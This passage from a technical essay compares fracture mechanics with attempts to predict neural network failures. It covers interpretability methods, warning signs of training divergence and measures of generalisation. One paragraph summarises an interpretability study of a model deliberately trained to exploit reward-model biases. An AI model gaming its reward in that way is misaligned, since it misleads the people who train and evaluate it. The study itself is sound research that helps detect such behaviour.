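Each graph covers one prompt because the attention patterns and corrections change with the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the substitute to an approximation of a curve that is accurate near one point and gets worse further away. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They usually needed an hour or two per prompt to get the overall picture, so a million prompts would take 500 to 1,000 working years. AI systems could do much of that work, but the result would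 still be a million separate graphs.

The transcoder also has weights that are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found these mostly hard to interpret, except in narrow areas such as addition, so they are of limited use as a description of the whole model.

Another problem is that the list of features depends on the size of the dictionary, even when the network stays the same. In the two-neuron example, activations of (½, √3/2) are the sum of the first two features, each with a strength of 1, so the penalty applies to a total strength of 2. If the dictionary also contains a fourth direction, (½, √3/2), the same activations can be described as a single feature with a strength of 1. Both descriptions are exact, but the second has half the penalty, so training will favour it if the combination is common enough. If the original features represented "red" and "square", the new one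 would represent "red square".

Researchers call this feature splitting, and it also happens in real models. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* gives the example of a "scientist" feature that splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features seemed to become more specific as the dictionary grew. A count of active deception-related features might therefore be one with a small dictionary and five with a large one, for the same model giving the same answer.

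The circuit that researchers find also depends on the method they use. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test on a toy network whose true circuit was known. The kind of transcoder that Anthropic used could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. The transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour but hid how the network computed it, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this substitution.

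A single number may still be possible even when a network has many possible descriptions. The components of stress at a point in steel depend on which axes an engineer chooses, but a formula converts one set of components into another, so engineers using different axes get the same K for a given crack. Nobody has a similar formula for feature dictionaries, though there is a hint that one could exist. Hu and colleagues cite work on independently trained autoencoders in which individual features were unstable, but the subspaces they occupied (the sets of directions that combinations of them can produce) were reproducible. A quantity that depends only on the subspace might therefore stay the same when the dictionary changes.

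Even if researchers agreed on a dictionary of features, they would still need a rule for combining those features into a load or a resistance. When two loads open the same crack, an engineer can add their values of K. The contributions in an attribution graph also add up, but their total is the input to the next feature on a particular prompt. It doesn't measure how much more load the model can take before it fails.

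Lindsey and colleagues studied a second model, which other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. A feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short dialogues that Lindsey's team tried, whatever the subject, so its presence did not show which answers would go wrong. The features for these biases did affect behaviour, since suppressing them cut the probability of one unwanted habit, adding a second rhyme after a poem, from about 48 to 12 per cent. But when the model recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup, most of the influence came from other features, including ones for herbs in ordinary recipes.

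Inactive features can also matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. If a name is familiar but the model lacks the relevant fact, it may invent an answer. A total of the active features would not reveal this cause, because the suppressed features add nothing to it.

Researchers also cannot find each component's share of the load by removing components one at a time. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers disabled attention heads and later parts of the network partly compensated, by an amount that varied with the input. They compare this with zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The surviving strands of the rope also take over a broken strand's load, but the rope's owner knows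 how they share it.

Finally, nobody has measured a critical value. The closest measurement in Anthropic's experiments is the strength of the push needed to change an answer. Replacing Texas with some other places, notably ones outside the US states, took a stronger push than replacing it with California. This measures how strongly one answer resists an artificial change inside the model, whereas the loads that matter here are training steps, unfamiliar inputs and fine-tuning examples. To establish a critical value, researchers would have to measure it on some models under one of these loads and show that it predicts failures in other models.

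The graphs also leave out part of the computation, including what determines which words the model attends to and whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct (its reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent).

### Looking for organs above the cells

In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Olah, one of the Anthropic researchers behind the circuits approach, treats features and circuits as a foundation for studying larger structures. Anatomy is mostly about organs and organ systems, and Olah asks whether neural networks have anything comparable to a heart or a respiratory system.

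Most of the evidence comes from networks that classify images. Their features often form families whose members differ in one variable, such as the angle of an edge, and the circuits connecting them vary in the same way. Such a family could reduce a long list of features to one variable. In image networks that designers had divided into branches, similar neurons gathered in the same branch. A small experiment suggested that undivided networks are organised the same way, but less visibly. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, a set of rough notes, adds that later layers have distinctive patterns of weights, rather like different tissues. Olah thinks language models probably contain similar structures, hidden by superposition.

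Finding an organ would show researchers where to measure, but they would still need the measurements. A doctor who knows about the heart can take a patient's blood pressure, but only data from many patients show which pressures are dangerous.

Olah's best argument for starting at the bottom is that researchers can easily find false support for a plausible idea about a network. Image networks contain dog-head detectors, and the layer just before them contains detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A simple classifier trained on that earlier layer would predict dog heads very accurately, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the layer already contained a dog-head detector.

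Olah also expects detailed theories to explain where coarse ones fail, as molecular physics explains why the ideal gas law stops working when a gas condenses. For example, the circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of a word and repeats what followed it causes a visible bump in the training loss of some language models. A coarse law for the loss would miss the bump unless someone knew about the circuit. But Olah accepts that the coarse theory can come first, just as biologists studied heredity long before they knew about DNA.

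### Starting from the behaviour of the whole

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) favour working top-down, as one would with other complex systems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks through their internal mechanisms, but they also provide a strong argument for working top-down. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they call neural networks a prime example of the pitfalls of reductionism. Access to every weight does not let researchers predict or control a network's behaviour as a whole, so a partial list of features is unlikely to be enough.

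Ayonrinde and Jaburi respond that researchers have to look for explanations above the level of weights, in the algorithms that networks learn. They admit that this depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that let networks generalise. *Interpretability through two lenses* takes a position in between and recommends searching for simple underlying principles as well as dissecting models.

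The history of fracture mechanics favours the top-down approach, since Griffith and Irwin did not have to describe a material's individual grains. But they could use the theory of elasticity, which already gave reliable equations for the stress in a solid body. Someone working top-down on a language model has no such equations and has to guess which quantities to measure.

Olah's dog-head example shows how such a guess can go wrong. A mistaken label does no harm while the number still predicts failure, but it becomes a problem when that correlation breaks, for instance on a picture with a snout, fur and eyes in the wrong places. Testing the number on new systems and unfamiliar inputs can expose the mistake without a full account of the circuits, so the objection is more a reason for strict transfer tests than for working up from individual features and circuits.

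### Putting a limit on the discarded detail

Renormalisation is a method from physics for working out which details of a system still matter at larger scales. A simple example uses the particles from the previous section, which hop at random along a line. Each round of renormalisation combines every pair of steps into one, then divides all distances by √2 to keep the spread the same. This multiplies the average drift per step by √2 and divides the skewness, a measure of how lopsided the distribution of steps is, by √2. After ten rounds, each step combines 1,024 original steps, the drift has grown 32-fold, and the skewness has shrunk 32-fold. Physicists call the drift relevant and the skewness irrelevant, because only the drift matters at large scales.

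In February 2026, Greenspan and colleagues proposed building interpretability tools on this idea. Such a tool would take a set of features, a cut-off scale, a behaviour to preserve and a permitted error. It would return a smaller set of features ranked by importance, and a limit on how much discarding the others could change the behaviour. The feature dictionaries described above come with no such limit.

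A limit of this kind is harder to obtain than it may sound. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of features, and a researcher discards 1,000 features that can each change it by at most 0.001. If their effects have random signs, together they typically change the output by about 0.03. If an attacker finds an input that makes them all change the output in the same direction, the total change can reach 1. Detail that is harmless on average may therefore matter a great deal in the worst case, which Greenspan and colleagues want to cover.

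Researchers have not yet found the right scale for coarse-graining a network, and guarantees that hold in idealised cases may weaken in real models. A feature can also shrink under coarse-graining but still have a definite effect on large-scale behaviour. Physicists call such a feature "dangerously irrelevant".

They also doubt that universality holds for networks in general. Physicists use the term when systems that differ in their details behave alike on a large scale. Universality would give researchers a reason to expect a critical value measured on one network to hold for another. Without it, a renormalisation tool might still limit the effect of discarded detail in one model, but researchers might have to repeat the analysis for every new model, or even after further training.

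### Learning mechanics and the missing level

The best argument for the learning mechanics that Simon and colleagues proposed in April 2026 is that some aggregate statistics of training already follow laws that developers can use. For example, the best learning rate (which sets the size of the training steps) normally falls as a network gets wider. Theorists worked out how to scale a network's settings so that the best rate stays nearly constant, so developers can find it on a small network and use it on a large one, much as engineers measure toughness on a small specimen and apply it to a bridge. The method works well at practical sizes, although the theory strictly concerns the limit of very wide networks and does not fully explain why.

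The work on addition supports Simon and colleagues' view that interpretability is still largely qualitative. Ameisen and colleagues compared their labels for arithmetic features with the model's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, a complete check that nobody can run on a feature for deception. They found many mistakes, such as the label "sums ending in 5" on a feature that responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

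Simon and colleagues also concede that learning mechanics cannot answer questions of meaning on its own. They leave the study of a model's goals and personality to a psychology of deep learning, the level furthest from their own.

Loss and sharpness do not determine which requests a network refuses. Suppose a network reads a request and has two output units, "comply" and "refuse". One copy is trained to refuse harmful requests and comply with harmless ones. A second copy starts with the weights of the two output units swapped and is trained on the same requests with the two labels swapped. Every training step in the second copy mirrors the one in the first, so the two copies have the same loss and sharpness at every checkpoint, because neither quantity depends on which output unit is which. But the second copy complies with exactly the harmful requests that the first refuses.

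No aggregate statistic that ignores the meaning of the outputs can distinguish these copies. This doesn't matter for predicting divergence, because if one copy's loss grows out of control, so does the other's, but it makes such a statistic unusable for predicting harmful behaviour. A circuit would show the difference, since features for a harmful request would promote "refuse" in one copy and "comply" in the other. But it would not show how much fine-tuning the first copy could undergo before it started to comply. A damage parameter for harmful behaviour has to be sensitive to meaning, as a circuit is, and also follow a numerical relation that holds for new models, as the best learning rate does.

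Simon and colleagues hope learning mechanics will establish when the basic assumptions of interpretability hold, such as that features correspond to directions in activation space. They list a formal definition of a feature among the field's open problems, so this work is at an early stage.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

In 2025 and 2026, interpretability researchers also disagreed about how much they need to explain. Simon and colleagues describe an ambitious camp that hopes for a full explanatory theory and a pragmatic camp that mostly wants interventions targeted at particular cases.

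The case for seeking a complete set of features is strongest for failures that no test has produced. Olah suggests that such a set might allow researchers to make claims about everything a model could do, including on inputs that nobody has tried. He calls this highly speculative. It is also unclear what a complete set would be, since the features change with the dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues caution that finding no problem with their present methods would be only weak evidence that a model was safe.

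Pragmatic researchers can reply that an intervention is useful if it works, even if nobody knows the right way to divide a model into features. The swap from Texas to California, for example, worked although the graph was incomplete. But success on one prompt or model doesn't guarantee success on the next, so researchers have to check each new case.

A damage parameter would require a less complete explanation of the network than ambitious interpretability researchers want. But it would have to predict failure in cases beyond those used to calibrate it, as the stress intensity factor K does in fracture mechanics.

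## Predicting that a training run will diverge

Of the three network failures, a diverging training run most resembles a breaking plate. The load is the learning rate, written η, which sets the size of the training steps. The damage parameter would be sharpness, and theorists can calculate its critical value without making a run diverge. But networks often reach that value and keep training normally, so developers have had to look for other warning signs.

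### The limit on sharpness

Think of the training loss as a landscape, where position represents the weights and height represents the loss. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss is roughly ½λe² above its minimum, where *e* is the distance from the bottom and λ is the curvature of the walls. The slope is then λe. Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves the weights downhill by η times the slope:

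new e = e − ηλe = (1 − ηλ)e

If ηλ is below 1, the weights approach the bottom from one side. Between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the bottom but ends closer to it than before. Above 2, each step ends further away, on the opposite side. Training in this valley is therefore stable only if

λ < 2/η

If the learning rate η is 0.01, the limit on curvature is 200. At a curvature of 210, each step multiplies the error by −1.1, so the error grows about 117-fold in 50 steps. At 190, the factor is −0.9, and the error shrinks to about half a per cent of its starting size in the same number of steps.

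A real network's curvature varies across a huge number of directions, and the direction with the largest curvature becomes unstable first. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, give the example of a valley with curvatures of 20 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.09, the curvature limit is about 22 and the weights settle at the bottom. At 0.11, the limit is about 18, so the weights swing more and more widely in the direction with curvature 20, even though they still settle in the other. Stability therefore depends only on the largest curvature, which is called the sharpness.

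The ratio ηλ/2 corresponds to the engineer's fracture ratio, since it reaches 1 at the limit. It has the advantage that the limit on sharpness follows from the training rule, whereas an engineer has to break specimens to measure toughness.

### What networks do at the limit

Cohen and colleagues tested the limit with full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole training set. They trained a small network on 5,000 photographs at a learning rate of 0.01. Its sharpness rose steadily to 200. The weights then began to swing further and further along the steepest direction, as the formula predicts, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later.

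According to the formula, the run should then have diverged. Instead, the loss resumed falling, though unevenly, and the sharpness stayed at or just above the limit for the rest of training. Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern in many kinds of network and called it the edge of stability. In another run, they lowered the learning rate partway through, which raised the limit from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at about 300, so the learning rate determines where it settles.

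Simon and colleagues list the edge of stability among deep learning's simple empirical laws, which they compare to Hooke's law for springs. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes the tendency of sharpness to rise as a material property of the model. The comparison with a material is loose because the rise also depends on the learning rate and the task.

Keeping a safety margin on ηλ/2, like the limit of 0.71 on the fracture ratio, would require a small learning rate, which slows training. In one image network trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228, so even keeping ηλ/2 below 1 throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009. In one of Cohen and colleagues' comparisons, a run that kept ηλ/2 below 1 took 3,700 steps, while one with a larger learning rate took 1,000.

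### Why crossing the limit is not failure

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains why these runs don't diverge. The simple calculation assumes that the curvature λ is the same everywhere in the valley, but in a real network it varies. When the weights are a distance *x* from the valley floor, the loss is higher by about ½λx². This extra loss is smaller where λ is smaller, so training pushes the weights towards the flatter part of the valley, and it pushes harder when they swing wider.

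Let *y* be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. A simplified version of their equations is

new x = −(1 + ηy)x

new y = y + η(α − βx²/2)

where α measures how fast ordinary training raises the sharpness and β measures how strongly the swings reduce it. If η is 0.01 and *y* is 10, the first equation gives the same factor of −1.1 as before. The swings keep growing as long as the sharpness is above the limit. When *x* reaches √(2α/β), the two effects on sharpness cancel out, and beyond that distance the sharpness falls. At twice the distance, it falls three times as fast as training would otherwise raise it. Once it drops below the limit, the swings shrink and the cycle starts again.

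A crack held open by a wedge can similarly start to spread and then stop, because K falls as the crack grows. In both cases, movement starts at the critical value, but failure depends on how the movement changes the driving force.

*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) supports this account with an analysis of two-layer linear networks. In these networks, an oscillation starts small and grows gradually as the learning rate rises past the limit.

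Damian and colleagues assume that only one direction is unstable. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found several unstable directions in a small transformer, the type of network used for language models. The curvatures in these directions were 5 to 14 per cent above the limit of 2/η. For a curvature 14 per cent above the limit, the simple formula predicts that the error will grow about 230,000-fold in 50 steps, yet the network kept training. Farid concludes that exceeding the limit does not by itself signal divergence.

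Sharpness therefore predicts when the swings will start, but not whether the run will fail. The distance √(2α/β) is a more promising measure because it sets the rough scale of the swings. Damian and colleagues used it to describe runs that recover, so it would need to be tested on runs that diverge before it could be used to monitor for divergence.

### The limit in language models

Developers usually train language models on small random batches of text, with a method called Adam. Adam uses momentum, which averages each step with earlier ones, and adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) derives the corresponding limit:

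λ < (2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

Here β₁ sets the amount of momentum, and λ is the adjusted sharpness, which is the largest curvature after the adjustment for step sizes. With the common setting of β₁ = 0.9, the limit is 38/η. *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (2021) had already estimated 40/η from experiments. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) confirmed that the adjusted sharpness settles near 38/η in full-batch training, while the ordinary sharpness usually keeps rising. Ordinary sharpness is therefore the wrong state variable to monitor under Adam.

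*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports that crossing the adjusted limit accurately predicted loss spikes in a model with a single weight. Language models behaved differently in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026), where Cai, Huang and colleagues studied models with up to 787 million weights. At various checkpoints, they replaced the real loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training at different learning rates. At one checkpoint, the approximation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the learning rate in use but diverged at 1.2 times, an increase that would have left the real training largely unaffected.

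Cai and colleagues found that most of the training runs were at this limit most of the time. A run moved away from it when the learning rate became small enough, for instance late in training, or when the batches were very small. A monitor based on this limit would therefore raise an alarm during much of a healthy run.

They also had to correct for directions in which the network's loss curves downwards, like the top of a hill. In these directions λ is negative and 1 − ηλ is greater than 1, so the quadratic approximation diverges at any learning rate, although real training does not.

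The computation needed to measure sharpness is no longer the main obstacle to using it. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related measure that takes fewer than ten extra runs of the model, and uses it to show rising sharpness in a model with 7 billion weights.

### Attention logits and their two thresholds

Another approach measures the part of a language model that is going wrong. For each word, an attention head scores every word it might take information from. This score, called an attention logit, is the dot product of two lists of numbers, the query and the key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each list. The softmax function turns the scores into shares of attention, and the ratio between two shares depends on the difference between their scores.

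If two words score 10 and 9, they receive 73 and 27 per cent of the attention. If every score becomes a hundred times larger, the gap grows from 1 to 100 and the first word gets practically all the attention. When this happens throughout a model, training can become unstable.

In 2023, Wortsman and colleagues found that high learning rates cause this growth, and that the largest attention logit can be used to predict divergence. They reported a threshold of about 10,000 at step 2,000, regardless of model size. This looked like a critical value that could transfer from small models to large ones.

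In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested the threshold on a different cause of failure. They trained some models on clean text at high learning rates, and others at a lower rate on text with random tokens (words or word fragments) inserted. They repeated each set-up 20 times with different random starting points. A run counted as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps.

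For the high learning rates, the threshold for the largest logit was about 4,000 at step 1,000. Zhang and colleagues had expected a lower value than Wortsman's because they measured earlier, in a shorter training run. But in the runs with noisy text, the largest logit never reached 4,000, even in set-ups where all 20 runs diverged. Divergence began to appear in these runs once the largest logit exceeded about 1,800. Both thresholds held for models of several sizes.

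A monitor set at 4,000 would have missed every divergence caused by noise. A monitor set at 1,800 would also flag high-learning-rate runs with logits between 1,800 and 4,000, which are safe by the 4,000 threshold. A logit of 2,500 is not enough on its own to predict divergence, because its meaning depends on the cause. Engineers face a similar problem when a plate is tougher in one direction than another, but they can record the direction of the crack. A developer may not know that the training text is noisy until the run fails.

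Even for one cause, the threshold is less precise than a toughness value. When a set-up exceeds it, at least one of the 20 runs is likely to diverge, but some remain stable. In another experiment, two of four runs diverged, although all four trained the same model on text with 15 per cent noise and differed only in their random seeds.

The logits are easier to control than to interpret. Zhang and colleagues used QK-layernorm, which rescales the queries and keys to a standard size before multiplying them. If each query and key has 128 numbers with an average square of 1, its length is √128, and the logit cannot exceed 128/√128, or about 11. Learned scaling factors can raise this limit somewhat. QK-layernorm prevented every divergence in their noisy runs, including those with 70 per cent noise.

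### A failure caused by rounding

Preventing attention logits from growing doesn't prevent every divergence. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) describes "time-bomb spikes", in which models fail after long periods of apparently healthy training. This happened even though all the runs used the same kind of rescaling. In one comparison, two models with 404 million weights each had nearly identical losses for most of training. Then the one with the higher learning rate stopped improving, and its loss rose without recovering.

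The cause was in the output logits, the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token. Adam tends to make the average of these scores drift. This drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. But computers round numbers, and they round larger numbers more coarsely.

Suppose two tokens have scores of 3 and 1, which give probabilities of 88 and 12 per cent. Adding 1,000 to both scores should not change the probabilities. But in bfloat16, a low-precision format common in training, the representable numbers near 1,000 are 4 apart, so 1,003 rounds to 1,004 and 1,001 rounds to 1,000. The gap between the scores doubles, and the probabilities become 98 and 2 per cent.

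Chen and colleagues trained small models with different levels of precision in the output layer. The output logits grew in every run that used Adam for that layer, but the run with the highest precision stayed stable. Logit size alone is therefore not enough to predict this failure. Rounding error is a better candidate, because it grew by orders of magnitude before each failure, and every remedy they examined kept it low. But they did not establish how much rounding error a model can tolerate, so no critical value is known yet.

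### Monitors for particular faults

In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend working out where a fault first leaves a lasting trace and measuring it there. They studied FlashAttention, a widely used method of computing attention quickly. It never stores the full table of attention logits, so reading the largest logit would require changing the program or repeating the calculation. At low precision, it can also introduce small errors that repeatedly push the weights in the same direction.

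Errors that all point the same way add up much faster than random ones, as with the discarded features in the previous section. So a persistent error eventually dominates recent weight changes, concentrating them in a few directions.

Huang and colleagues measured this concentration with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that share the change. Four equally strong directions have a stable rank of 4. If one becomes twice as strong as each of the others, the stable rank drops to (4 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4, or 1.75.

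Researchers trained an 8-billion-weight model with and without a deliberate rounding fault. By step 15,000, the stable rank of the faulty model's recent weight changes was 51 per cent of the healthy model's. The stable rank of the weights themselves was still 96 per cent of the healthy model's, because the weights included all the changes accumulated since the start of training. At that point, the faulty model's loss was still falling and its test accuracy still improving. Its loss began to rise at about step 19,000, so monitoring the stable rank of recent changes could have given a warning about 4,000 steps earlier.

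But it is unclear how far the measure should fall before the monitor raises an alarm. Another version of the measure, which counts directions by their effect on attention, was about 13 per cent below normal 4,000 steps before that failure. With a milder fault, it was 25.8 per cent below normal only 1,000 steps before the loss rose. The monitor also needs a healthy run for comparison, which would be very expensive for a large model.

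Huang and colleagues also studied routers, which choose the parts of some large models that process each token. They measured the router's entropy, which is high when it spreads its choices across many parts and low when it concentrates on a few. This can reveal routers that have become too rigid, but no single threshold suits every model, because average entropy in working public models ranges from 49 to 94 per cent of the maximum. The FlashAttention fault changed router entropy by less than 0.6 per cent at step 15,000, when the attention measure already showed a clear difference. A measure that responds only to some faults helps identify the cause of a problem, but it can miss other faults.

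### Spectral alignment

*Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure intended to detect more than one kind of fault. Each layer of a network amplifies its input most strongly along one direction. Spectral alignment is the cosine of the angle between an input and that direction. In a healthy layer, it is positive for some inputs and negative for others, so the average is near zero. If it has the same sign for nearly all inputs, the layer no longer distinguishes between them properly, and a feedback loop can make its weights grow.

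In a test on a model with a FlashAttention rounding problem, the average alignment fell below −0.2 by step 6,671, and the loss exploded around step 11,000. In a test on a different model with too high a learning rate, the average fell to about −0.2 by step 76, and the loss exploded around step 647. The average stayed near zero in each model's stable run.

Other measurements were less consistent. The largest amplification in a layer, for example, reached 7.5 in a stable run of the first model, but the second model failed at about 2.5. The size of the gradients fell from 0.08 to 0.01 in the first model as the problem developed.

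The similar signal in two different models is encouraging, but Qiu and colleagues chose which layers to examine after another measurement had shown where the problem was. A developer watching a new run would have to monitor many layers, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm. Two stable runs are also too few to measure the false alarm rate. A monitor that wrongly flagged half of all healthy runs would still have a one in four chance of flagging neither of them.

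### Loss spikes in a large training run

*K2-Horizon*, published in November 2026, provides evidence from a much larger run. It describes six open language models, the largest with 375 billion weights, and records how often their losses spiked. A spike began when the loss exceeded its recent level by more than five times its usual variation. Spikes are a less serious failure than divergence because most were brief, but some forced the developers to return to an earlier checkpoint.

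The developers tested whether the gradient norm, which measures the overall steepness of the loss, could predict spikes in the largest model. The norm helped predict a spike only in the last ten steps before it. In the first phase of training, an increase of one standard deviation in the norm multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9. Values from 11 to 100 steps before the spike did not measurably improve the prediction. The developers suspect that the late rise in the norm may be part of the spike itself.

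Even this short warning would produce many false alarms. The first phase had 267 spikes, including those on abandoned branches, over at least 210,000 steps, so the chance that a spike began at any given step was at most about 1 in 800. If the relation held at high values, a gradient norm three standard deviations above normal would raise the chance to about 1 in 115, and more than 99 per cent of alarms at that level would be false.

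One series of spikes suggests that a better predictor may exist. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The developers restarted repeatedly from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within the next few steps. A restart from step 196,000 got past this point without a spike. The saved model or optimizer state was probably already close to failure at step 199,500. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with smaller models, in which skipping the text that triggered a spike only postponed the next one.

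The K2 developers used an alarm based on the loss itself. If the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and rose above 1.2 at least once, the system returned to an earlier checkpoint. These thresholds are specific to that run's loss range, so developers have to reset them if the range changes. The alarm limits the damage after a spike has begun but doesn't predict the spike.

### Scores on the seven tests

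The table scores each quantity as a predictor of divergence, except the gradient norm, which is scored as a predictor of spikes. "Partial" means the evidence supports only part of the requirement.

| Quantity | Named failure and load | Sufficiency | Transfer | Independent critical value | Useful lead time | Growth law | Range of validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partial | Partial |
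| Largest attention logit | Yes | No | Partial | Partial | Partial | No | Partial |
| Rounding error in output logits | Yes | Untested | Untested | No | Unmeasured | No | Partial |
| Concentration of attention updates | Yes | Untested | Untested | No | About 4,000 steps in one run | No | Partial |
| Spectral alignment | Yes | Untested | Partial | No | About 570 and 4,300 steps | No | Unknown |
| Gradient norm | Partial | No | No | No | Ten steps at most | No | Unknown |

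Sharpness would score much better if failure meant the start of growing oscillations rather than divergence. Its limit follows from theory, holds for many networks in full-batch training, and changes with the learning rate as expected. Researchers have also proposed using sharpness to predict errors on new data, but that is a different failure and needs its own tests.

The attention logit partly meets the requirement for a critical value because Zhang and colleagues found the same thresholds in several models. They still need to fix the thresholds in advance and count the missed failures and false alarms in new runs. The lead time also varies, and it was zero for the earliest divergence, which occurred at step 1,000, when they took the measurement.

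Spectral alignment is the most promising of these quantities for a general warning, because its signal was similar in two models with different faults. To test whether alignment alone can predict divergence, researchers could collect runs with the same alignment but different model sizes, training data and faults, then compare how often they diverge. They would need to choose which layers to measure and what threshold to use beforehand.

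The *K2-Horizon* developers have published their training logs and 380 checkpoints, which could help with such tests. However, the largest model has only 68 published checkpoints, and its main training phase alone took 450,000 steps, so most of its checkpoints are thousands of steps apart. That spacing may be close enough to study faults that build up slowly, but it is too wide to catch the start of a spike that lasts four steps.

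## Predicting errors on new data

A network that trained without trouble may still give wrong answers to inputs it has not seen. If those inputs come from the same source as the training data, a developer can estimate the error rate by holding back some labelled examples from training and counting the network's mistakes on them. With 1,000 examples and a true error rate of 10 per cent, the estimate will usually be within 2 percentage points. A more elaborate measure is useful mainly when the inputs will change or when nobody has labelled them.

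Most of the proposed measures address the easier case, predicting the generalisation gap, which is the error rate on new data from the same source minus the error rate on the training data. Researchers calculate these measures from the weights, sometimes using the training data too, so the values don't change with the new data. A classifier might get 5 per cent of daytime photographs wrong and 30 per cent of night-time ones, using the same weights for both. Unlike K, such a measure doesn't include the load, so at best it could serve as a resistance.

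### Norms and the test of forty measures

Norms measure the overall size of the weights. A network with small weights tends to change its output slowly as the input changes, so it is less able to fit chance patterns in the training data. The parameter norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. To get the path norm, one multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output and adds up the products.

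*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), was the first large test of norms and other measures, covering about 40 measures and more than 10,000 image classifiers. For the main set, they chose three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, learning rate and batch size, and trained a network for each of the 2,187 combinations. They stopped every run at about the same training loss, because otherwise the loss alone could have predicted the gap between training and test error.

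They scored each measure by rank correlation, which is 1 if it always puts two networks in the right order, 0 if it does no better than a coin toss and −1 if it is always wrong:

| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on each layer's largest amplification | −0.54 | 23% |
| Parameter norm | 0.07 | 54% |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 69% |
| Sharpness | 0.40 | 70% |
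| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of each weight | 0.48 | 74% |

Sharpness here depends on the smallest change to the weights, in the worst direction, that pushes the training error above 10 per cent. It scored highest, at 0.48, but this is less impressive than it looks. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure based only on a network's depth, and otherwise random, would score 0.36.

A measure that predicts well on average can still fail completely in some cases. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) compares pairs of networks that differ in one setting, such as having two layers rather than three. The researchers repeated each comparison with different random seeds and discarded those where the difference in error was too small to distinguish from noise. Each of the 24 measures they tried got the direction of the difference wrong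 every time for at least one change of setting.

Most measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training data, but the effect of changing depth was much harder to predict. One of the better measures, based on flatness, worked well when the depth went from three to four but failed completely when it went from four to five.

The two tests also gave different results for norms. In Jiang's tests, several norms ranked networks trained with different learning rates in the wrong order, whereas Dziugaite and colleagues found that norms handled changes in learning rate better than other measures did. The two sets of networks differed in several ways. For example, most of Jiang's used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. A measure that works on one set of networks may therefore fail on another, even when both sets consist of small image classifiers.

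More recent work makes norms look like worse predictors. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained the same image network on the same pictures of clothing with two common training methods. At a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 with one method and about 0.1 with the other, Adam. Reducing Adam's learning rate to 0.001 raised the path norm to 100,000 or more. The test error barely changed, so the path norm fails the sufficiency test.

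Another measure they examined was much less sensitive to training settings, but its values were nearly the same for handwritten digits, clothing and colour photographs, even though the error rates were very different. Zhang and Louis had more success with the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training labels. This probability tracks how difficult the data are, but by design it doesn't depend on how a network was trained, so it can't distinguish a good training run from a bad one.

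### The rescaling objection

Sharpness has a more basic problem, which the two-weight network from the first section illustrates. We can write its loss as ½(aw − 2)², where *a* and *w* are the weights. Any weights whose product is 2 give the right output, and the sharpness at such a point is

a² + w²

The sharpness is 4 if both weights are √2 and about 400 if *a* is 20 and *w* is 0.1. The two copies compute the same function, so they make the same errors on new data.

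In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved that this problem affects networks built from rectifiers, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying a rectifier's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The network therefore gives the same answer to every input if all the weights entering a layer are multiplied by 10 and all the weights leaving it are divided by 10. With a suitable factor in place of 10, this rescaling can make the sharpness as high as we like.

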